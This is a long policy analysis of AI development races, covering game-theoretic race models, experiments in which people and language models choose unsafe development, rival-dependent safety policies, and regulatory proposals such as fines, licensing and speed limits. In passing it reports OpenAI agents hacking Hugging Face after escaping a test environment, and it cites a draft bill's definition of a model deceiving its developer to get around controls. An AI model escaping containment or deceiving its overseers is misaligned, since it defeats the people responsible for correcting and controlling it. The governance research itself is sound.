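If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, three firms never settle on a 50 percent research share, however strong the contest between them. The same total danger is then concentrated in fewer months, so each month spent at a dangerous level adds more risk, and hurrying through becomes partly a safety measure. With a nine-month takeoff, a firm whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better by slowing almost to a stop or by going as fast as it could than by matching them. At Gan's baseline contest strength, all three firms go as fast as they can.

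The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. Discounting and the hazard externality would then push firms past the 50 percent share even without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, which would be too low for the calibration to work. Gan argues that these estimates cover futures in general, and that a takeoff at full speed should be riskier. This is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much riskier a takeoff would be.

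The case for delay also depends on safety research making progress during it. Without that progress, extra months would only prolong exposure to the danger, and even a shared rule wouldn't slow anyone down.

### When the danger drops out of the comparison

Tan models two players who must each decide whether to be the first to deploy AGI. Suppose a working AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other player, and deploying costs 10. There is an 80 percent chance that it works, and otherwise each player loses 1,000. The leader's expected payoff is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130, and the follower's is −0.2 × 1,000 = −200. Both players expect a large loss, but the leader's is smaller by 70.

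Now make the disaster ten times worse. The leader expects −1,930 and the follower −2,000, and leading is still better by 70. The expected loss is the same for both players, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. In general, if V is the value of a working AGI, p the chance that it works, S the follower's share, D the loss from a disaster and I the cost of deploying, the payoffs are

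leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

follower: SpV − (1 − p)D.

A player prefers leading to following when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)p), which is 12.5 in the example. But deploying has a positive expected value only when V exceeds (I + (1 − p)D)/((1 − S)p), which is 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A worse disaster raises only the upper limit, which widens the region.

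The incentive to race grows if each player thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose each believes that its own system would work 80 percent of the time but its rival's only 70 percent. The advantage of leading then rises from 70 to 170, or to 1,070 if the disaster is ten times worse. The players who most fear a catastrophe therefore have the most reason to hurry, even though two rivals can't both be right that they are the safer one. For this reason, Tan expects little from a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows everyone how bad things could get, unless it leads governments to change the payoffs.

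In Tan's account, waiting is safer under nuclear deterrence than in the AGI race. A state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive if its rival also fears retaliation, so the prospect of destruction discourages only attacking. In the AGI race, a player that waits still suffers if its rival causes a disaster.

This comparison assumes that if one player doesn't deploy, the other will. Suppose instead that both can wait and get 0, and that if both rush, each is equally likely to be first:

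| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −200, −130 |
| **A rushes** | −130, −200 | −165, −165 |

With the same numbers, this is an assurance game. The size of the disaster does matter. If the loss were 100 instead of 1,000, a player that deployed first would expect to gain 50 and would have no reason to wait.

Tan replies to this kind of objection that the race is already under way, so a player can no longer influence whether the rival accelerates. A better reason to expect a rush is that if the value of AGI keeps growing, it will eventually pass 262.5, and from then on each player would deploy regardless of what the other did. Each would want to move just before that point to avoid coming second, then just before the other's earlier move, and so on back into the suicide region. Tan compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment, and so doesn't work out whether the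 players could prevent this rush.

The paper's remedies change the payoffs. Developers could be required to put down a large deposit, which they would lose if they deployed without independent safety certification. To make the players as cautious as they would be if they decided jointly, the deposit would have to be twice the loss to each, or 2,000 in the example. Tan admits that nobody could post such a deposit for a global catastrophe. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize, and in the example the loser would have to get 49 percent of it.

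### The assumptions behind the disagreement

| | Fudenberg and Koh | Gan | Tan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a player chooses | A speed, which it can change at any time | One research share for the whole takeoff | Whether to deploy first |
| What its rivals do if it holds back | They may see it and hold back too | They keep to the shares they have chosen | They deploy |
| Reward for being ahead | Higher profits while the lead lasts | Better odds of a prize | Nearly everything |
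| Effect of a greater danger | Makes pacing easier to sustain | Slows firms if the prize stays the same | None, or more haste |

The second row explains most of the difference between the models. A shared danger makes a firm slow down only if slowing down makes a disaster less likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it can, because the rival may slow down too. In Gan's model, firms can't respond to each other as they go, so a firm that slows down removes only the danger it would have added. In Tan's model, a player that holds back removes none of the danger, because its rival deploys instead.

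Whether rivals slow down also depends on what they lose by falling behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls slightly behind earns slightly less, and it can return to racing if its rival cheats. In Tan's model, coming second is final, so a firm has no later round in which to punish a rival that cheated.

Frontier developers release new models often and watch each other's releases closely, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions better than Tan's single deployment. But much of their progress is internal, and there are more than two of them, which makes it harder to see which developer has stopped cooperating and to respond without punishing everyone. The assumptions would fit less well if AI improved so quickly that a few months' lead became permanent. Tan thinks that checking on rivals would calm the race while neither side was close to AGI. Near the end of the race it could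 do the opposite, because a player that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system.

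## Evidence on whether competition lowers safety

The race models assume that developers cut back on safety under pressure from rivals. The evidence comes from laboratory games, companies' safety policies and disclosures about testing before release. It suggests that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, and it shows that two leading developers have made some safeguards depend on what rivals do. None of it compares how careful the same developer is with and without a close rival.

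### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 340 people play a race online in pairs. Each player represented a company competing with another for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose safe or unsafe development at the same time, then saw what the other had chosen. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Each round also paid a small amount:

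| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and, from the fifth on, had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. At a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Losers kept their small earnings however many unsafe choices they had made.

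Under these rules, a player can gain a lot from a little unsafe play. In a nine-round race, two players who are always safe tie and get 59 units each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins outright. Even at the 90 percent maximum risk, one unsafe choice brings only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so the unsafe player averages 99 units. But if both players are always unsafe at that maximum, they average about 7 units each.

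From the second round on, participants chose unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer at 90 than at 60, but they were not. The 10 percent group is harder to compare with the others because the researchers added it later and it had a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of it and 34 percent of the other two groups combined. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers could no longer show that the level of risk mattered. How much participants liked to gamble, which the researchers had measured beforehand by offering them a choice of lotteries, did not matter.

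The opponent's last move mattered more. If a player had just chosen safe, their odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just chosen unsafe, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. In the researchers' pre-planned analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, this effect was about half as large and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

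The claim in the title, that falling behind drives people to take risks, has weaker support. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, each extra step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left the player's first choice out of the analysis. After a round in which the player had chosen unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, so the patterns need to be tested with new players before anyone relies on them.

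Every participant had a rival and faced the same prize, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been safer with less competition. Earlier contest experiments give some reason to think they would have been. According to the researchers' review, people often take bigger risks when more of the reward goes to the winner, and when they have little chance of winning.

### Language models in the same race

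Pham and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's two models chose it 22 and 33 percent of the time.

Individual models also varied less than people did. The researchers grouped similar sequences of play into eleven patterns. People used all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of the human average, but about half its games fitted none of the patterns.

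Some models responded to risk much more strongly than people did. Claude Opus 5 almost always played unsafely at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Gemini-3-Flash's unsafe play fell from 100 percent to 54 percent, while GPT-5-nano's hardly changed. Instructions had an even larger effect. Telling a model that its company's executive liked rather than disliked risk raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

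The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the language models. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of rivals, although many of the theoretical race models would predict that it would. But the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, and there were only ten races of each kind.

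It's unclear how well any of these models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one other model, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the rules. The model recalled them correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. An unsafe choice by a model like that may be a mistake rather than a response to competition.

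### How far the games apply to companies

Players in the human experiment risked a couple of pounds and about 20 minutes, whereas an AI company risks billions and has months to decide and staff who can object. Higher stakes could make a company more careful with what it has, but they also make the prize more tempting. An AI accident could also harm many outsiders, while the players could harm only themselves. Some people who gamble with their own money would be more careful with somebody else's safety, though a company also has investors pressing it to grow.

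The games are most useful for showing that a rival's choices can affect people who have no special liking for risk. This gives some support to the copying strategies in the evolutionary race model. The games can't show how often a company would cut a safety test, or by how much, because the players couldn't talk to their rivals or hire auditors, and they faced no regulator.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

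Frontier developers publish policies that set out which safeguards they will have in place before they train or release a dangerous model. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its policy, the Preparedness Framework, to cover the case where another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If that happens, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards on the more protective side.

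Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, but one argument for it doesn't depend on market share. Keeping a dangerous capability from criminals is a weakest-link good, so a strict safeguard at OpenAI achieves less once a rival offers the same capability without one. The conditions would rule out many excuses for weakening safeguards if an outsider enforced them. But under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership makes the decision, with oversight from a board committee.

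Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped that general promise and made three narrower ones that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
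| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, has catastrophic risk contained | To match or exceed their safety, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Under the second promise, Anthropic acts like a player in an assurance game, who cooperates if the others do. But the promise applies only if every relevant competitor is careful and can prove it, so one careless or secretive company releases Anthropic from it. None of the promises requires a delay when the race is close and one rival is careless, which is among the most dangerous situations in many of the race models.

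Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. In April 2026 it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that was right. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, kept the three promises and attributed the new approach to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. It added that this situation hadn't yet arisen. The policy is therefore evidence of what Anthropic expects competition to do, not evidence that competition has already removed a safeguard.

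In its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic blamed competition, but also tests that couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and a political climate hostile to regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards also looked impossible for one company to build. The think tank RAND had described a security standard designed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic would have faced this last problem even without competitors.

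*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, treats the collective action problem as the main justification for the changes. Readers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic complained that the company had abandoned many earlier commitments. But a writer from Anthropic, speaking in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that earlier versions had always let the company revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

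A company may say that competition forces it to abandon an expensive promise because this is true, or because it wants an excuse. Its policies would look the same in either case.

### Time for testing

Developers in a hurry can save time by testing less before release. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In its April announcement, OpenAI wrote that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. Experts would still do "deep dives" to check that those tests measured the right things. OpenAI attributed the faster pace to technical advances and didn't mention competition.

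A developer can spend fewer days on testing without missing anything if software can run in an afternoon what used to take a team a month. That doesn't work for tests that need people or laboratories. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether AI helps people with biological work, and the results were ambiguous. Anthropic explained that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A developer that released models less often could wait for the results.

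In October 2024 Anthropic also disclosed shortcomings in its own testing. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and some of the tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid "rushed elicitation". The episode shows that testers in a hurry can miss things and that testing more often can make each test worse, but it isn't evidence of pressure from rivals, because Anthropic set the deadline itself.

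In July 2026 Anthropic began allowing its regular risk reports to describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic expects the extra time to make the reports more thorough. The change also means that a report can leave out a model released in the month before publication.

These disclosures suggest that testing has trouble keeping up with development, but they don't establish why development is so fast. Rivalry could be the cause, though a company with no rivals would also want to sell better models sooner.

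### Talk of a race

Some researchers worry that talking about an AI race could help to start one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), cited by Fernández Domingos and Han, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that such talk can undermine cooperation on responsible development. In an assurance game, this can happen without any change in the payoffs. Suppose a developer should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If speeches about a race lower its estimate from 60 to 40 percent, it should speed up. The rival then has more reason to speed up too, so the speeches help cause the race they described.

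Anthropic's policy could also have this effect. When a company announces that it can't promise to hold back alone, its rivals learn not to count on it doing so.

The experiment can't test the argument, because all the participants read the same instructions about technological supremacy. A version that described the same choices in neutral words would show how much of the unsafe play came from the wording. Pham and colleagues did something similar with Qwen, presenting the game through eight different stories. The model never chose the unsafe option in the technology story, but chose it up to about a third of the time in others. This is weak evidence about wording, because the model also failed the accompanying test of its understanding of the game.

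The argument is weaker if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because trust alone wouldn't stop them racing. Keeping quiet about a real race could even do harm if it meant nobody asked for rules to slow it down.

### Low safety without rivalry, and rivalry that raises safety

A developer with no rivals can still spend too little on safety, because it doesn't bear all the harm it causes. Making the developer pay for the public's losses would fix this, but removing competition wouldn't. Poor tests also lower safety, because a company can't find out whether its model is dangerous, however much it spends, if no known test can determine that.

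Competition can also make products safer, as in Tsoy's model when businesses compete for customers. Companies may also copy each other's precautions. Anthropic says its safety policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months, which it calls a "race to the top". Some companies now also use filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. But the only evidence that Anthropic caused these changes is its own account, and the other companies may have made them because they were worried about the same risks.

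Customers can reward only the reliability they can see, so competition could improve everyday reliability while weakening precautions against rare disasters. Developers still sometimes take such precautions despite commercial pressure, as they did when they announced delays in autumn 2026.

### Telling the explanations apart

More than one of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different things:

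| Explanation | When a developer should do more safety work |
|---|---|
| Rivalry lowers safety | When its lead grows, or when a common rule binds its rivals too |
| Developers don't pay for harm to outsiders | When it becomes liable for that harm, whatever its rivals do |
| Tests are too poor to act on | When somebody invents a better test |
| Talk of a race lowers trust | When it comes to believe that rivals will hold back, even if its lead hasn't changed |
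| Competition rewards reliability | When rivals get closer, but only on faults that customers notice |

To check these predictions, researchers would need records of when testing began for each release, how many hours staff spent on it, and which known problems remained when the model was released. An embedded evaluator could collect these records. Researchers could then see whether testing gets shorter just after a rival's launch.

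Even that comparison could mislead, because a technical advance can lead several companies to release models around the same time and also change how long testing takes. A better test would be a rival's delay that had nothing to do with the developer under study, such as one caused by a fire at the rival's data centre. If the developer then tested for longer, weaker competition would be the likely reason. The White House's decision to block Anthropic's Fable in June 2026 might have provided such a test for OpenAI, but officials also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 later that month.

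## Government regulation as a change of incentives

A developer that tests for an extra month gives its rivals a month's head start. If the law makes every developer test for that month, they all finish a month later, in the same order. In Han and colleagues' example with a 60 percent risk of disaster, two safe developers each get an average payoff of 51 per round, and two unsafe ones get 31. But when an unsafe developer faces a safe one, the unsafe developer gets 61 and the safe one gets 1. An enforced rule removes the outcomes in which only one developer is careful. Both should therefore want the rule, even though each would break it if nobody would notice.

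Companies have begun to make this argument themselves. OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that shared standards would stop cautious developers from falling behind, and complained that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called a six-week delay at Anthropic "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

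### Disclosure duties

A disclosure law requires developers to publish their safety plans, test results or accident reports, but doesn't forbid any model. Careless developers then have more to lose, because customers, investors and courts can see their carelessness. Disclosure also helps in an assurance game, where a developer will be careful if it can see that its rivals are. A regulator can easily check that a document exists, but needs access inside the company to check that it is true.

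American states have mostly chosen this instrument. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and makes an office in the state's Department of Financial Services responsible for implementing these rules, according to the bill text from the New York State Senate. Illinois passed SB 315 shortly before members of Congress published a federal draft in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

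In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes all three as transparency laws and explains why Anthropic supported them before asking for anything stricter. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have produced useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Waiting was also risky, because by the time people understand what a technology does, it may no longer be easy to manage. Disclosure was meant to produce the evidence for better laws. By 2026 Amodei thought the evidence was strong enough for binding rules.

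A company can also write one document for the regulator and work from another. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Anthropic did this with SB 53 by writing a compliance framework alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He values the risk reports that developers publish, which often contain embarrassing admissions, but he can't see how a law could specify a report that an unwilling company would find hard to game.

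### Testing, and the power to block a release

If a model can't go on sale until it passes a test, a developer gains much less by skipping precautions, because a model that fails earns nothing while the developer fixes it. Amodei's plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential* is modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Government or licensed private testers would check models trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release, with protections against political favouritism.

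The European Union already has some of these powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must evaluate such a model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding access to a model, fining the developer or ordering it to withdraw the model. But the developer does its own testing and doesn't need the Commission's approval before release. California and New York don't require approval either. The White House nonetheless held back two models in June 2026, so the American government can evidently delay a release without a licensing law, though such a law would at least define when it may do so.

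The regulator has to tell dangerous models from safe ones, which current tests often can't do. Suppose 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of those but fails 10 percent of the safe ones. It blocks 4 dangerous models and 9 or 10 safe ones, and lets 1 dangerous model through. Developers would have good reason to complain that most of the blocked models were harmless, and the public might trust the dangerous one more because it had passed.

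A test before release can also come too late. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face escaped from a test environment, so a rule about public sales would not have stopped them.

A law can also set the wrong standard. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban artificial superintelligence permanently, pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require approval before deployment. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*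 (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

Thresholds based on computing power are much clearer, but they go out of date. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability, and a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, would therefore rather the law license independent experts to judge each developer's safety plan than set fixed technical standards.

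### How large a fine has to be

A fine lowers the payoff from unsafe development only if the regulator detects the breach. In Han and colleagues' race model, the prize is 10,000 and an unsafe developer finishes in 67 rounds. If the regulator catches unsafe development with probability q and charges a single fine F, the fine costs an unsafe developer an average of qF/67 per round.

A developer that cuts corners against a safe rival gains 61 − 51 = 10 per round, so the expected fine, qF, must exceed about 670 to deter it. Against an unsafe rival, the developer gains 31 − 1 = 30 per round, so qF must exceed about 2,000.

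| Chance of detection | Fine that makes safety better if the rival is safe | Fine that makes safety better whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 670 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 1,300 | 4,000 |
| 25% | 2,700 | 8,000 |
| 10% | 6,700 | 20,000 |

A fine between the two amounts turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which the developers also need to trust each other. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, the larger amount is twice the whole prize.

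These figures assume that the developer can always pay. If a disaster bankrupts it, the regulator can collect only in the 40 percent of cases without a disaster, so every fine in the table has to be two and a half times as large. At a 50 percent chance of detection, the fine would then equal the prize. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* makes a similar case for licensing and testing in advance, since nobody can pay for a catastrophe afterwards.

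Actual fines look small next to these. A bill from 2025 set a minimum of $1 million a day for deploying an advanced model without taking part in a federal testing programme. A year at that minimum comes to $365 million, less than 4 percent of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent in 2025, though Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged that the fine would hurt even the largest companies. The EU's maximum fine for general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with large sales elsewhere, the Commission's power to take a model off the European market may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

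Punishment can also do harm where the danger is small. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers who can punish unsafe ones, for instance by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them. Punishing slows both the punisher and the target. But if the prize is large, a punishment severe enough to stop both developers makes safety spread throughout the dilemma zone, where unsafe play would otherwise take over. In the example, with equal numbers of each type, safe developers average 25 per round and unsafe ones 15, because safe developers still do well when they meet each other.

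If punishers lose very little by punishing, safe development can spread even when the risk is low and developers would earn more by hurrying. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Like their earlier work, this analysis leaves out harm to outsiders, so their boundary allows too much unsafe development. A regulator who wants to avoid both mistakes has to know how dangerous the work is and who is breaking the rules.

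### Subsidies and rewards

A subsidy raises the payoff from being careful. In the example, safety costs 1 per round in direct spending, but reimbursing developers for it would hardly change their incentives. A safe developer facing an unsafe one would get about 2 per round instead of 1, and could still get 31 by cutting corners too. Safety lowers a developer's payoff mainly by slowing it down. To make safety the better choice whatever the rival does, the government would have to pay each safe developer 30 per round. For two developers over 100 rounds, that comes to 6,000, or 60 percent of the prize. A fine large enough to have the same effect would cost the developers nothing if both obeyed.

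Han and colleagues modelled a reward that compensates safe developers for lost time. A safe developer can speed up another safe developer, for example by sharing staff or knowledge, but slows itself down a little by doing so. If helping slows the helper by 0.1 of the normal safe speed and speeds up the other by 0.3, two safe developers who help each other each move at 1.2 times the normal safe speed. In several of their scenarios, such rewards kept development safe and made it faster, without the over-regulation that punishment can cause.

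Rewarding safety work gives developers a reason to relabel their existing work as safety work, so whoever pays the reward has to be able to tell the difference. Funding safety research that also improves a product may speed up the race.

### The price of computing power

Governments can also make computing power more or less expensive, through taxes or subsidies. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. With X_p spent on performance and X_s on safety, a developer's performance p and safety s are

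p = B × X_p^β and s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

A and B are constants, and s is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so the probability of avoiding one is s/(1 + s). The exponents α and β set how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The exponent θ measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as the system becomes more powerful. Jensen and colleagues interpret a high θ as a large "safety tax", because making a system safe then means giving up a lot of performance.

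When the developers are identical, a higher price makes disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, a developer has a 50 percent chance of avoiding disaster, and a price rise leads it to halve its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 2, the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 59 percent, because the lower performance reduces the risk by more than the lower safety spending raises it. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to 46 percent.

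Computing power is comparatively easy to observe, since advanced chips are expensive and mostly sit in large data centres. But nobody has measured θ for frontier models, so a government wouldn't know whether a tax on computing made the race safer. The same result implies that if the safety tax is large, falling computing prices make the race more dangerous, even without a change in policy. Companies can't enter or leave the race in the model, so it can't show whether a tax would drive out small developers.

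The government could instead subsidise one developer's computing power. In the model, a large enough subsidy can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favoured one can spend on safety instead of performance. A smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely by increasing performance while the developers are still competing.

If the safety tax is large, it is often better to subsidise the more productive developer, because helping a weaker one catch up makes both cut corners on safety. Subsidising a developer that is much more worried about safety than its competitors typically helps too, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more worried often makes things worse. The government would find it hard to tell which developer is the most worried, because they would all claim to be. Even if it picked correctly, it would create something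 close to a monopoly over a very powerful technology.

### Speed limits

A speed limit reduces what a developer can gain by hurrying. In Gan's model, which started from very pessimistic assumptions, a common rule cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent. To enforce such a rule, a regulator needs a way to measure speed. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, backed by a new organisation. It proposed exempting companies below a significant capability threshold from licences and audits. OpenAI would have needed a measure of capability that its rivals also accepted.

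On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. He worries about full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. He compared his proposal to the control rod in a nuclear reactor (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*).

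The comparison fits because the wait matters most when development is fastest. Suppose each generation of models helps to build the next, and work on the next begins only after a 90-day wait:

| Time to build one generation | Generations per year without the wait | Generations per year with it |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 37 | 3.7 |

The rule would allow no more than about four generations of models a year, however quickly the models could build their successors. A company could keep working with its older models during the wait, so the rule would slow it less than the table suggests.

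A regulator can't see from outside which model a research team is using, so it would need computer records or someone inside the company. A developer might also split a large advance into several small ones, none of which counts as "much more capable", or describe capability research as safety work. Both are much easier when safety and capability research overlap.

### The proposals of 30 November 2026

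The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei proposed for a law covering only frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe them as follows:

1. Companies would assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also report serious incidents.
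2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit the models. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, in an arrangement similar to bank supervision.
4. Companies would observe the waiting period.
5. Regulators could stop a company from training or deploying a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he didn't propose any thresholds.

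The third principle would supply much of the information that the other four depend on. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz reports that the access is less than an employee would have, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A law could require full access and punish evaluators who leaked what they saw.

OpenAI published its proposals a few hours after Amodei's. It wants limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. It also wants developers to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

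OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. If a law relied on perplexity alone, developers could stay within the limit while improving their models in ways that perplexity doesn't measure.

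Amodei wants the law to determine when a company must stop, whereas OpenAI would leave this to standards that developers agree on among themselves. OpenAI didn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, its proposal makes restraint easier to agree on but leaves each developer with the same reason to cheat.

Casar said slowing down wasn't enough and repeated his call for a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he thinks companies can build it safely. Only the first reason is about collective action. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant country and company. If he wouldn't, better enforcement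 won't settle his disagreement with people who want to stop.

### Federal bills and small developers

Congress had passed no law on frontier models by the start of December 2026. The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July with the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks and report incidents, and licensed private verifiers would review the largest developers. Reportable incidents would include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026).

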